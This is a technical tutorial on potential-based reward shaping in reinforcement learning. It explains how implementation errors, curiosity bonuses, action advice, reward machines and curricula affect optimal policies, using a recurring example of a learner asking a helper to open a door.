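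Two other explanations remain untested. The critic may be unable to predict the shaped values from such a narrow view. The software also rescaled rewards during training, which may have distorted the shaping signal.

#### How far the results reach

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two small grids and one set of PPO settings, which they did not tune for each reward. With ten runs per condition, a few failures can change an average considerably. They chose the shifted potential only after seeing the failed runs, and their results on deaths and loops are exploratory.

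The design also doesn't separate the effect of shaping from the effect of extra information. Some of the shortest-path potential's benefit may come from access to the full map rather than from shaping. Giving the same distances directly to the critic would have tested this. It was expected that such information might help more when the agent sees less, but the study found no clear evidence that the size of the view changed the benefit.

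## Keeping the guarantee when the formula is applied

Potential-based shaping takes only a few lines of code, but a mistake in them produces no error message, and the learner may still improve. If the shaping rewards no longer add up to −Φ(s₀) in every episode, however, they can change which policy is best.

### The end of an episode

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The learner's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so they also affect the first term, γ^N Φ(s_N). In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes (2017) removes this term by setting the potential to 0 at the last step, whatever state the learner is in. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the rule also works when several states can end an episode and when episodes vary in length.

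Without this rule, shaping can change which action is best. Suppose the helper is holding one end of the crate, and each of the robot's two actions ends the episode. Lifting delivers the crate with probability 0.4 and otherwise drops it, while stopping delivers nothing. The potential is 0.5 in every state where the helper holds the crate and 0 in all others, and γ = 0.9.

| Action | Expected task reward | Shaped return, terminal potential set to 0 | Shaped return, potential left in place |
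|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 |

In the last column, the robot does better by stopping. In training, this mistake would show up as episodes that end in promising states without success.

Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential can also change the optimal policy, because that potential is discounted by γ^N, where N is the length of the episode. With γ = 0.9 and a terminal potential of 1, a robot that fails after two steps gets 0.81 from the potential. One that succeeds after ten steps gets 0.349 from the potential and a discounted task reward of 0.387, for a total of 0.736, which is less than the robot that fails gets.

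When a potential is learned, nothing in the learning process makes the network output 0 at terminal states. Bahrpeyma advises imposing the zero value explicitly. That constraint should stay in place even where it seems to do harm, as in the lava task, where negative potentials in other states at first rewarded the agent for dying. Raising those potentials above 0 removes that reward and keeps the guarantee, which lowering the lava's potential would break.

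A time limit needs different treatment if it is only a convenience of training. The task could have continued from the last state s_T, so the learner should count the value it still expected there, which under shaping is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). If the potential of s_T stays in place, the last step contributes

γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}) + γ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γV(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})

and Φ(s_T) cancels. If the program sets the potential to 0 but still adds the critic's estimate, the result is wrong by −γΦ(s_T). With a potential of −10, that is a bonus of 9 for being in that state when time runs out. When the limit belongs to the task, as with a delivery deadline, running out of time is a real ending. The potential should then be 0, the program should add no further value, and the state should include the time left.

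### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that change as the learner trains, using

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

Here Φ_k is the potential used when the learner is in s, and Φ_{k+1} is the one used when it arrives in s′. The program must use the same potential value for a state when the learner arrives there and when it leaves on the next step.

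In the four-cell corridor, with potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, suppose the designer raises the potential of cell 2 to 0.7 just as the learner arrives there. The correct shaping rewards are 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.43, then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.02, then −0.8. Their discounted sum is still −0.2. If the program uses the old 0.5 for the arrival and the new 0.7 for the departure, the sum is −0.38, so the learner loses 0.18 for passing through cell 2. If the potential had fallen instead, the learner would have gained a bonus. This error occurs when code calculates both terms from one version of the potential at each step and then updates the potential before the next step. Updating only between episodes avoids the problem.

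According to Bahrpeyma, the theorem requires that shaping not change the task, that the potentials stay within fixed bounds, and that each potential be known when the learner needs it. Terminal potentials must again be 0. Under these conditions, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ₀(s₀), and updates to the potentials can come from any source, including human feedback. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that shaping with changing potentials, unlike shaping with fixed ones, isn't equivalent to choosing starting Q-values.

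The guarantee applies to a task whose state includes everything the potential depends on. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, adding the time to the state is enough. If it depends on the weights of the learner's own network, the state has to include those weights, and a result about that much larger task doesn't carry over to the original one.

#### Stored experience

Many value-based methods keep past transitions in a *replay buffer* and learn from each one several times. If the potential changes after a transition is stored, the implementer has to choose which version to use.

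Leaving old shaping rewards in the buffer can distort the comparison between actions. Suppose the helper never responds. The robot tries waiting in a state with a potential of 0.2, then tries calling in the same state after its potential has risen to 0.6. Both attempts end the episode in failure, so the buffer contains −0.2 for waiting and −0.6 for calling. Calling looks worse by 0.4, although the two actions are equally useless.

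Bahrpeyma warns against updating only part of a stored reward. If the program recalculates γΦ(s′) with the latest potential but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both terms with the latest potential gives a valid fixed-potential reward for that moment. The program should therefore store the states, the task reward and the type of ending, and calculate the shaping reward F when it uses the transition. Each change to the potential still slightly changes the values the learner has to learn, and the theorem doesn't establish how well a neural network adapts to those changes.

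### Advice about actions

A potential can mark a state as promising, but designers often have advice about actions, such as "call the helper if the crate is heavy". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore gave a potential to each pair of state and action. Their *look-ahead advice* is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the learner's next action. The intermediate terms cancel as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. The learner must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it compares actions.

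If the agent doesn't add the potentials back before comparing actions, good advice can discourage the action it recommends. For the crate robot with the responsive helper, calling succeeds one step later with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.36 after discounting, and not calling is worth 0. Suppose the designer recommends calling by giving it a potential of 0.5 and gives not calling a potential of 0. The learned values approach −0.14 for calling and 0 for not calling, so a robot that compares them directly won't call. Adding the potentials back restores the values to 0.36 and 0, so the robot calls.

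*Look-back advice* uses the previous action instead:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action) / γ

If the last action of an episode counts as having a potential of 0, the shaping rewards from any point onwards add up to minus the previous state-action pair's potential divided by γ. The current action can't change that amount, so the learner doesn't need to add anything back. But the reward now depends on the previous pair, which the current state may not record. Harutyunyan and colleagues also note that the 2003 paper gave a theory only for look-ahead advice.

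#### Turning any reward into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted designers to be able to write any reward they liked, such as 1 for each move right or down, and have the program find a matching potential. Call the designer's reward R†. While the learner estimates Q, it also trains a second value function Φ on the reward −R†. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

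Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the look-ahead reward equals the designer's reward on average. On the 20 by 20 grid where the direct bonus had taught the learner to move in a loop, a learner using this version learned much faster than one without shaping. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the total shaping reward was −Φ₀(s, a), so if Φ started at 0, there would be nothing to add back and the best policy would stay the same.

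These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. A learner that receives exactly R† on average has the same incentives as one that receives R† directly, and an arbitrary R† can change the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The total is −Φ₀(s, a) only when counted from the first step of training. When counted from a later step t, it is −Φ_t(s, a), and by then Φ_t is no longer 0.

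They confirmed this on a 2 by 2 grid, with an "expert" that gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the method did not converge to the best policy, even when the initial share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%. The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so they couldn't have exposed the problem.

Adding back Φ_t instead of Φ₀ restores the guarantee. In the same test, the corrected learner found the best policy despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the learner adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, and this discourages the recommended action.

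Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler method, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the advice has no influence. PIES learned faster than the unshaped learner when the advice was good, and still found the best policy when it was bad. But on the small grid, the best fading period was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose between them in advance.

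### Curiosity bonuses

The size of a curiosity bonus depends on training history, for example on how well the learner can already predict what it sees. The bonus therefore isn't a difference between fixed potentials of states, and it can change the best policy. A well-known example is the "noisy TV", a screen of random images that can keep a learner watching indefinitely because it never becomes predictable.

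#### Taking the bonus back

The method of Forbes and colleagues, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), pays each bonus F_n as usual until the last step of an N-step episode. The learner then receives

−(F₀/γ^{N−1} + F₁/γ^{N−2} + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Suppose the first two steps of a three-step episode have bonuses of 0.3 and 0.2, with γ = 0.9. The last step's bonus is −(0.3/0.81 + 0.2/0.9) = −0.593, so the discounted bonuses sum to 0.3 + 0.18 − 0.48 = 0. Because they sum to 0 in every episode, the best policy stays the same. The proof assumes that episodes end and that no bonus depends on actions the learner takes later. Most curiosity bonuses meet the second condition, but "empowerment", which rewards states according to how much the learner's future actions can influence what happens, doesn't.

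Subtracting the bonuses late in the episode keeps them attractive for longer, but it also makes states near the end look bad. A normalised version reduces this bias by subtracting the average bonus at each step. Forbes and colleagues tested both versions on a key-and-door grid task. With the largest bonus, the normalised version converged after 1.26 million steps, against 6.07 million for the uncorrected bonus, and its final episodes were shorter (51 steps against 62). The version without normalisation never learned the task, and neither did an agent with no bonus. With the smallest bonus, the uncorrected version converged slightly sooner.

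*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents *generalised reward matching* (GRM), which allows bonuses to be subtracted earlier. The program must subtract each bonus exactly once in total, adjusted for discounting, and never before the learner has received it. With a delay of one step, the shaping reward is F_t − F_{t−1}/γ, where F_t is the bonus at step t. This has the same form as look-back advice with the bonus as the potential.

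Cancelling the bonuses at the end of an episode causes serious problems when episodes are long, because dividing by γ^{N−1} magnifies the final penalty. With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 2.7 for an episode of 100 steps and about 23,000 for one of 1,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. PBIM never scored, although they ran each version only once. GRM worked best with a delay of one step but still scored significantly less than the uncorrected bonus. A version of PIES did well until its bonus had almost faded, then got worse and never recovered.

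#### Taking it back only after success

Repayment in every episode also means that a failure that made progress and one that made none have the same total. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, therefore subtract the bonuses only when the agent succeeds. Their agents followed instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key", and earned a bonus λ for completing simpler ones, such as going to the red ball, at most once each per episode. To stop a failure from paying more than a success, they require

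λ < γ^H r_H / m

where H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment and m is the number of simpler instructions. The agents learned from less experience in four of six tasks, with little or no gain in the other two.

This limit comes from comparing individual episodes, so it may not protect the best policy when success depends on chance. With γ = 0.9, episodes of at most ten steps, a reward of 1 and two simpler tasks, λ can be up to 0.174. Suppose the crate robot has time either to call the unreliable helper, which is worth 0.018, or to complete a simpler task, which earns a bonus of 0.1 but doesn't deliver the crate. The robot will learn to choose the simpler task, even though the bonus is below the limit.

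#### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

*Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), introduced in the same 2025 paper as the Montezuma tests, lets the total bonus depend on the learner's actions. It uses separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy on the task reward, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall. If the action is at least as good on the task reward, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

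Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.1 on the task reward and +0.3 on the bonus. The total of +0.2 would make a bad action look good, so ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.2. If the bonus advantage were only +0.05, the total would already be negative and ADOPS would change nothing.

The method doesn't need episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the training algorithm settles only on *stable* policies, which can't be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. Value estimates are inaccurate early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038).

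The assumption that the critics are accurate is hard to meet when the task reward is sparse. Before the first success, the critic for the task reward may estimate a value of 0 for every action. ADOPS then treats all actions as equally good and can't identify a bonus that leads the agent away from the goal.

#### Potentials over the whole history

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state includes the learner's entire history. A potential can then depend on what the learner has experienced, such as the number of different states it has visited since training began. The shaping reward is γ times the potential of the new history minus the potential of the old one.

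They prove that in meta-learning, where training searches for a good learning algorithm across many tasks, any such potential leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove a second guarantee, which also requires the potential to be bounded and never fall as training goes on. Bahrpeyma summarises this guarantee as approximate, meaning that the learner's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin, however small, of the best task return. A bounded potential that never falls can't keep rising by a noticeable amount, so the incentive to seek novelty runs out. A running count of surprising images on a noisy TV has no upper limit, so it wouldn't qualify unless the designer capped it.

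| Method | Treatment of the bonus | Main assumptions | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Subtracts all bonuses at the last step | Episodes end; bonuses don't depend on later actions | The best policies |
| GRM | Subtracts each bonus once, possibly earlier | Same as PBIM | The best policies |
| ADOPS | Corrects bonuses that would reverse a comparison | Accurate values; training settles on stable policies | The best policies once training has converged |
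| History-based potential | Pays for changes in a potential over the history | Potential is bounded and never falls | A nearly optimal policy late in training |

### How to check an implementation

1. **Log the shaping total.** For each episode, add up the discounted shaping rewards and compare the sum with −Φ(s₀). Use the rewards that actually reach the learner, after any rescaling or clipping. If a time limit cuts the episode off, the sum should be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential changes, use the version in force at the start of the episode. For PBIM the total should be 0, while ADOPS has no fixed total to compare with.

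| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An error of γ^N times the potential of the last state | The terminal potential isn't 0 |
| Different totals for different routes, such as −0.078 for the straight walk through the corridor and −0.033 with a detour | γ is missing from the shaping formula |
| Correct totals until the potential first changes | Arrival and departure use different versions |
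| Correct totals before rescaling but not after | The software alters the rewards |

2. **Run a loop by hand.** Before training, script a few actions that return to the same state after k steps. The discounted shaping rewards should add up to −(1 − γ^k)Φ(s), which is −0.038 for going from cell 1 to cell 2 and back. Then let the script finish the episode, and check that the total is −0.2. Do the same for an episode that fails and one that runs out of time. Scripts are especially useful for sparse tasks, because an untrained learner may never reach a success and so never run the code for that ending.

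3. **Evaluate on the task reward alone.** At regular intervals, run separate test episodes without shaping rewards. If the potential is fixed and the formula is correct, the average shaped return and the average task return should rise together. If the shaped return rises while the task return stays flat, the learner is collecting extra reward without getting better at the task. With look-ahead advice, the learner must still add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses actions in these tests.

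4. **Compare with an unshaped run.** Use the same settings, the same number of steps and several random seeds. Choose a version of the task that the unshaped learner can solve, such as one where the helper always comes, and train until both learners stop improving. They should end up with equally good policies. Repeat the test with a deliberately misleading potential, which should at most slow learning down. If the shaping totals are correct but the shaped learner still ends up worse, the likely cause is the training process, for example potentials on an unsuitable scale or a critic that can't predict the shaped values.

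## Designing the intermediate reward for a goal that needs a helper

Suppose a learner is in a locked room and its goal is just outside. Only a helper in the corridor can open the door. The helper doesn't learn, and while a request is pending, it opens the door with a fixed probability q at each step. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If the learner hardly ever asks but q is well above 0, the problem is exploration, so shaping is worth trying.

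### Stages, state and potentials

The designer starts by listing the stages of the task and giving each one a potential:

| Stage | Potential | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | Ask, or do something else |
| Request pending | 0.3 | Wait, or withdraw the request |
| Door open | 0.7 | Walk through |
| Goal (terminal) | 0 | – |

The learner stands in the same room before and after asking, so its position doesn't show which stage it has reached. The state therefore needs one entry for whether a request is pending and another for whether the door is open. Without them, asking in what looked like the same state would earn different rewards depending on whether a request was already pending, and the learner couldn't work out when to stop asking and wait.

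The potentials rise with progress, stay between 0 and 1, and return to 0 at the goal. They don't have to match the true chance of success, which the designer may not know. With γ = 0.9 and a helper that responds at once, the learner receives these shaping rewards:

| Step | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner asks | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 | 1 | 0.270 |
| Helper opens the door | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.297 |
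| Learner reaches the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.7 = −0.70 | 0.81 | −0.567 |
| Total | | | 0 |

The total is 0 because the starting potential is 0. With the task reward included, the last step still gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the helper is slow, each step of waiting gives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03. Withdrawing gives −0.3, so early in training the learner has a reason to wait a little before giving up.

### Testing for loops

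Before training, the designer can work through the sequences that a learner might exploit:

| Sequence from the start | Shaping rewards | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, wait one step, door opens, goal | 0.27, −0.03, 0.33, −0.70 | 0 |
| Ask, then withdraw | 0.27, −0.30 | 0 |
| Ask, wait one step, fail at a deadline | 0.27, −0.03, −0.30 | 0 |

The deadline in the last row is part of the task, so it counts as a real ending with a potential of 0. After asking and withdrawing, the learner is back where it started with no net gain, so it can't collect extra reward by asking repeatedly. The penalty for withdrawing has to be 0.30 to cancel a gain of 0.27, because it comes one step later and the discount shrinks it.

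A plain bonus of 0.27 for every request does not cancel in this way. A learner that asks and withdraws forever collects the bonus on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.27/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. One that asks once and walks through the door gets 0.27 + 0.81 = 1.08, even if the helper responds at once. The best policy is therefore to keep asking and never leave the room. To prevent this, the bonus would have to stay below 0.19, or below about 0.02 with γ = 0.99.

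Such failures happen in practice. In one of the key-and-door tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, a reward function written by a language model gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Hand-written bonuses for reaching milestones raised success to 100% in the same task. However, the agent always needs the key in that task, whereas asking for help may be the wrong choice.

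### Whether to ask or go alone

Now suppose the room has a back exit, and the learner can reach the goal alone in five steps, for a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Whether asking is better depends on q.

Let V be the value of having a request pending. At each step, the door opens with probability q, after which the learner can collect its reward of 1 on the next step. Otherwise the request stays pending. If the learner keeps waiting,

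V = 0.9 [ q · 1 + (1 − q) · V ]

so V = 0.9q/(0.1 + 0.9q). Asking takes one more step, which makes it worth 0.9V:

| q | Ask and wait | Go alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.656 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.656 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 0.657 | 0.656 | Almost equal |
| 0.1 | 0.426 | 0.656 | Go alone |
| 0 | 0 | 0.656 | Go alone |

The two choices are equally good at q ≈ 0.30. Shaping leaves this threshold where it is. It lowers the value of a pending request from V to V − 0.3 and adds 0.27 for asking, so the shaped value of asking is

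0.27 + 0.9(V − 0.3) = 0.9V

as before. The route through the back exit has a potential of 0 throughout, so its value doesn't change either.

If a request is already pending, withdrawing it takes a step, so going alone is worth only 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590, and waiting is better if q is above about 0.16. With q between 0.16 and 0.30, the learner shouldn't ask, but it should wait if a request is already pending. Shaping preserves this distinction too, because it subtracts 0.3 from the value of both waiting and withdrawing.

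A one-off bonus of 0.27 for the first request would stop the endless loop but still lead to the wrong choice, as it did for the crate robot with light crates. Even if the helper never responds, asking, withdrawing and then taking the back exit would be worth 0.27 + 0.81 × 0.656 = 0.801, more than the 0.656 from taking the back exit directly. With potential-based shaping, the same detour is worth 0.531.

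The potentials affect which option the learner tries first. Asking gives 0.27 immediately, while the first step towards the back exit gives 0. A learner with an unhelpful helper may therefore keep asking for a while before it discovers the exit. The designer can reduce this bias by giving the cells along the back route rising potentials as well.

### The cost of the helper's time

So far, the learner's only penalty for asking is delay. If the helper has other work, the designer may want the learner to ask only when help is worth the interruption. The penalty for interrupting has to go into the task reward rather than the shaping rewards, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether or not the learner asks.

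Suppose the designer tries to discourage asking by lowering the potential of a pending request from 0.3 to −0.1. The learner now gets −0.09 for asking, but it gets 0.73 instead of 0.33 when the door opens, and the total for the episode is still 0. The learner may be slower to try asking, but its final policy will ask just as often.

A task reward of −0.1 for each request can change the optimal policy. With q = 0.5, asking now has a value of 0.636, so going alone is better. The value of q above which asking is better rises from about 0.30 to about 0.58. If the penalty exceeds 0.154, the learner should never ask, because going alone is better even when the helper responds immediately.

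As described earlier, a penalty on calls could stop the crate robot from calling before it had learned that calls were useful. Shaping can offset this at first. With the original potentials and a penalty of 0.1, asking gives an immediate reward of 0.17, so the learner still has a reason to try it. The designer also has to decide when to apply the penalty. Penalizing each request makes sense if the request itself interrupts the helper. If only opening the door takes the helper's time, the penalty should apply when the helper opens it, but then requests that the helper ignores carry no penalty.

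### Requests that lapse and helpers the learner can't see

Suppose a request can lapse instead of staying pending. On the next step, the helper either opens the door, with probability q, or drops the request, and the learner has to ask again. A dropped request moves the learner from a potential of 0.3 back to 0 and gives −0.3, just as withdrawing does, so the loop still earns nothing. The task is harder, though, so with q = 0.5, asking until the door opens is worth 0.681 instead of 0.736, and the threshold for asking rises to about 0.45. The same potentials work for both kinds of helper, and the learner finds the right threshold from experience.

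If the helper silently drops requests, the learner can't tell whether to wait or ask again. The program might detect the dropped request and assign the right potential, but the learner would see rewards change for no visible reason. An acknowledgement from the helper would solve this. Failing that, the state could include the number of steps since the last request.

A hidden fact about the helper can also change the best policy. Suppose the helper is on duty in half of all episodes, with q = 0.5 when it is on duty and q = 0 when it isn't, and the learner can't see which. Each unanswered step lowers the probability that the helper is on duty, from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/5. If the learner asks, the best plan is to wait two steps, then withdraw and use the back exit. This is worth about 0.563, which is less than going alone from the start.

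Adding a light that shows whether the helper is on duty lets the learner ask for help when the light is on, for a return of 0.736, and go alone when it is off, for 0.656. Its average return rises to 0.696. No potential could achieve this, because shaping can't give the trained agent information it lacks when it acts. A designer should therefore check what the learner can observe about the helper before adjusting the potentials.

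### Reading potentials from a task automaton

For longer tasks, writing down stages and potentials by hand becomes tedious. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to automate this. A *reward machine* is a small automaton, a diagram of stages connected by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with an event, such as "door opens", and the reward for it. The program detects events and updates the machine's stage, which the learner sees along with the environment's state. This gives the learner the record of progress that the locked-door design needs. As Bahrpeyma points out, a potential on the stages of a fixed machine never changes during training, so the original theorem covers it once the state includes the stage.

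To calculate the potentials, the program treats the machine as a small task in which the learner can choose any arrow. For the locked door without the back exit, this gives values of 0.81 when alone, 0.9 with a request pending and 1 with the door open. These are the optimal values if the helper responds at once, so they would be the ideal potentials for such a helper.

The calculation leaves out q because it treats "helper opens the door" as something the learner can choose. When q = 0.1, it gives a pending request a value of 0.9, but the true value is 0.474 if the learner keeps waiting. A designer who has measured q can easily assign that probability to the door-opening transition and recalculate.

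Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negatives of the calculated values as potentials. In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. The potential is −0.9 before the robot has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at every ending. As in the lava task, failure then earns a positive shaping reward: breaking a decoration earns 0.9 before the robot has the coffee and 1 afterwards. The negative sign also means that, by the formula, the robot earns more for doing nothing before it has the coffee (0.09) than for collecting it (0). The positive potentials in the locked-door design avoid both problems.

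In experiments, shaping improved ordinary Q-learning on two grid worlds but did not help in tasks with continuous states. It also worsened a hierarchical method that trained a separate policy for each arrow, and the researchers weren't certain why.

#### When the program may misread an event

A reward machine depends on detecting events correctly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies learners with unreliable detectors. The program keeps a *belief*, a probability for each stage of the machine, and averages the stages' potentials weighted by those probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that the helper received a request, the potential in the locked-door design is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and asking gives a reward of 0.216 instead of 0.27. In a coffee-delivery task, this kind of shaping sped up learning, and final performance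 was similar.

The belief can rise without new evidence because the program treats each detector reading as independent, even when the learner stands still and the same detector repeats the same reading. In one worked example, the belief that the learner has collected the coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 after two more readings from the same spot. If the belief affected only the potential, any gain would be temporary. But Parac and colleagues also calculate the task reward from the belief, so a false belief that the task is complete can earn real reward or end the episode early. They report that repeated readings had little practical effect. Still, when several detectors were noisy, a correct hand-written machine did worse than a learned one, because small probabilities of false completion added up over the episode. If a simulator can check whether the learner has reached the goal, it is safer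 to base the task reward on that check.

Their potentials also break the rule about terminal states. In the coffee example, success has a potential of 4 and failure has a very low one, although both are terminal. The shaping therefore adds a bonus for success and a large penalty for failure. Both encourage success, but they could lead a learner to avoid a risky attempt worth making. The similar final performance suggests that the shaping did no harm in the task they tested.

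#### Doors that open only while someone helps

Yalcinkaya and colleagues used task automata in a setting similar to the locked door. Two or four agents move through rooms whose doors open only while an agent stands on a matching button. Each agent has its own automaton, such as "reach token 6, then token 8", and the team earns a reward of 1 only when every agent has finished. An agent's potential is 0 until its automaton is complete and 1 afterwards. Without this shaping, training produced only poor policies.

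In one episode, an agent with no task of its own stood on a button so that its teammate could finish by reaching one token instead of two. The shaping could not have taught it this, because an agent with nothing to complete has a potential of 1 from the start and gets the same shaping reward at every step, whether it helps or not. The incentive to help came from the team's reward. The agents all learned together, and each saw the full state of the game and everyone's tasks. The problem is harder for a learner that can't see whether its helper is busy.

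### When the learner never reaches success

Even with shaping, a learner may never succeed at a long task. In one task that Wang and colleagues tested, the agent had to move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. No reward they tried, including the hand-written one, raised the success rate above 0.8%. Other methods produce early successes by changing where episodes start or how the helper behaves.

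#### Starting near the goal

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains a robot first from states close to the goal and then from ones further away. It finds new starting points by taking short random walks from earlier ones where the robot succeeds sometimes but not reliably. For the locked door, the designer would start training with the door open, then with a request pending, and finally with the learner alone.

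The designer can't skip the last stage, because the learner would then never practise asking for help. The crate robot never practised asking either, because it started with its helper already there.

*Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) measured how much such starts can help. The program moves a task's starting point back towards the true start after repeated success, and closer to the goal after repeated failure. If progress stalls, it tries a harder start. The reward and the learning algorithm stay the same, and all tests begin from the true start. In two of the six settings, final success rose from 0% to 100%. It rose from 46% to 95% in a key-and-door task, but only from 62% to 63% in one maze.

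They also found that tasks may need different schedules. In one experiment, a robot arm trained on both pushing an object and placing one on a shelf. Under a shared schedule, the easy starts were withdrawn too soon for the shelf task, and the arm ended with no successes on it. With a separate schedule for each task instance, success on the shelf task reached 61%. Rooms with prompt helpers and rooms with slow ones might need separate schedules for the same reason.

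Changing the starting points preserves the optimal policy, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the learner got there. This assumes that the state includes everything relevant. Suppose again that the helper is on duty in only half of all episodes, and that the designer takes the "request pending" starts from successful episodes. The helper was on duty in all of those, so the learner will value asking at 0.736. The true value is about 0.563, and going alone is better. Enough further training from the true start should correct this. The method also requires a simulator that can restore any state, including the helper's, which is rarely possible with physical robots.

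#### Using demonstrations

Demonstrations can supply the starting states. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) starts the learner from states in a few demonstrations and moves the starting point backwards along each one. It then switches to the task's ordinary starting states and concentrates on those from which the learner can only just succeed. *FlashRFCL* (2026) uses the same two phases in fast simulation, and moves the starting point back only after the learner has succeeded in a set number of recent episodes from the current one.

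Using demonstrations only as starting points leaves the task reward unchanged, so the optimal policy stays the same. Adding a reward for copying the demonstrator can change the optimal policy. If the demonstrator always asks for help, the learner may keep asking even when q = 0.1 and the back exit is better. To recover the original optimum, the designer has to phase out the copying reward and keep training on the task reward alone.

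#### Scripting the helper

If the designer controls the helper, the simplest way to produce early successes is to make it always respond at first and then lower q to its real value. This changes the environment, so it can change the best policy. With q = 1, asking is worth 0.810 and beats the back exit, so if the real q is 0.1, the learner has practised the wrong choice.

Training with the real helper restores the original optimum, but the learner may not find it. Once it has enough experience with the real helper, its estimate for asking and waiting falls to 0.426. If it never used the back exit while the scripted helper was there, its estimate for that route may still be near 0, so asking still looks better. The designer should therefore keep some exploration after the change. If the real q is above 0.30, asking is the best choice throughout, so this problem doesn't arise.

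| Method | What it changes | Does it keep the original optimum? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Reward | Yes | A helper that sometimes responds |
| Bonus for each request | Reward | Not in general | A bonus small enough for the task |
| Starts near the goal | Starting states | Yes, if the state is complete | States the simulator can restore |
| Demonstrations as starting points | Starting states | Yes, if the state is complete | Successful demonstrations and restorable states |
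| Reward for copying demonstrations | Reward | Only after it has been phased out | Good demonstrations |
| Scripted helper | Environment | Only after the real helper returns | Control of the helper during training |

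## When the helper is learning as well

In the locked-door design, the helper responded with a fixed probability. If the helper is learning too, its behaviour changes during training, and so does the learner's best policy. For example, asking for help becomes worthwhile only once the helper starts responding. With several learners there is no single best policy to preserve, so researchers ask whether shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

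### What shaping preserves

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves equilibria when several agents are learning. If we hold every agent's policy fixed at an equilibrium except one, the remaining agent faces a single-agent task in which the others are part of the environment. Shaping changes the return of each of its policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so a policy that was a best response before shaping is still one afterwards. The same argument applies to each agent, however many of them receive shaping rewards.

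Lu and colleagues proved the result separately, for games in which each agent has its own task reward and its own potential. They also proved that any other form of shaping reward changes the equilibria of some game. Their proof requires a potential of 0 at terminal states, while Devlin and Kudenko's uses episodes that never end, so that the last potential shrinks to 0.

This guarantee is weaker than policy invariance, because one equilibrium can be much worse than another.

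### A two-by-two help game

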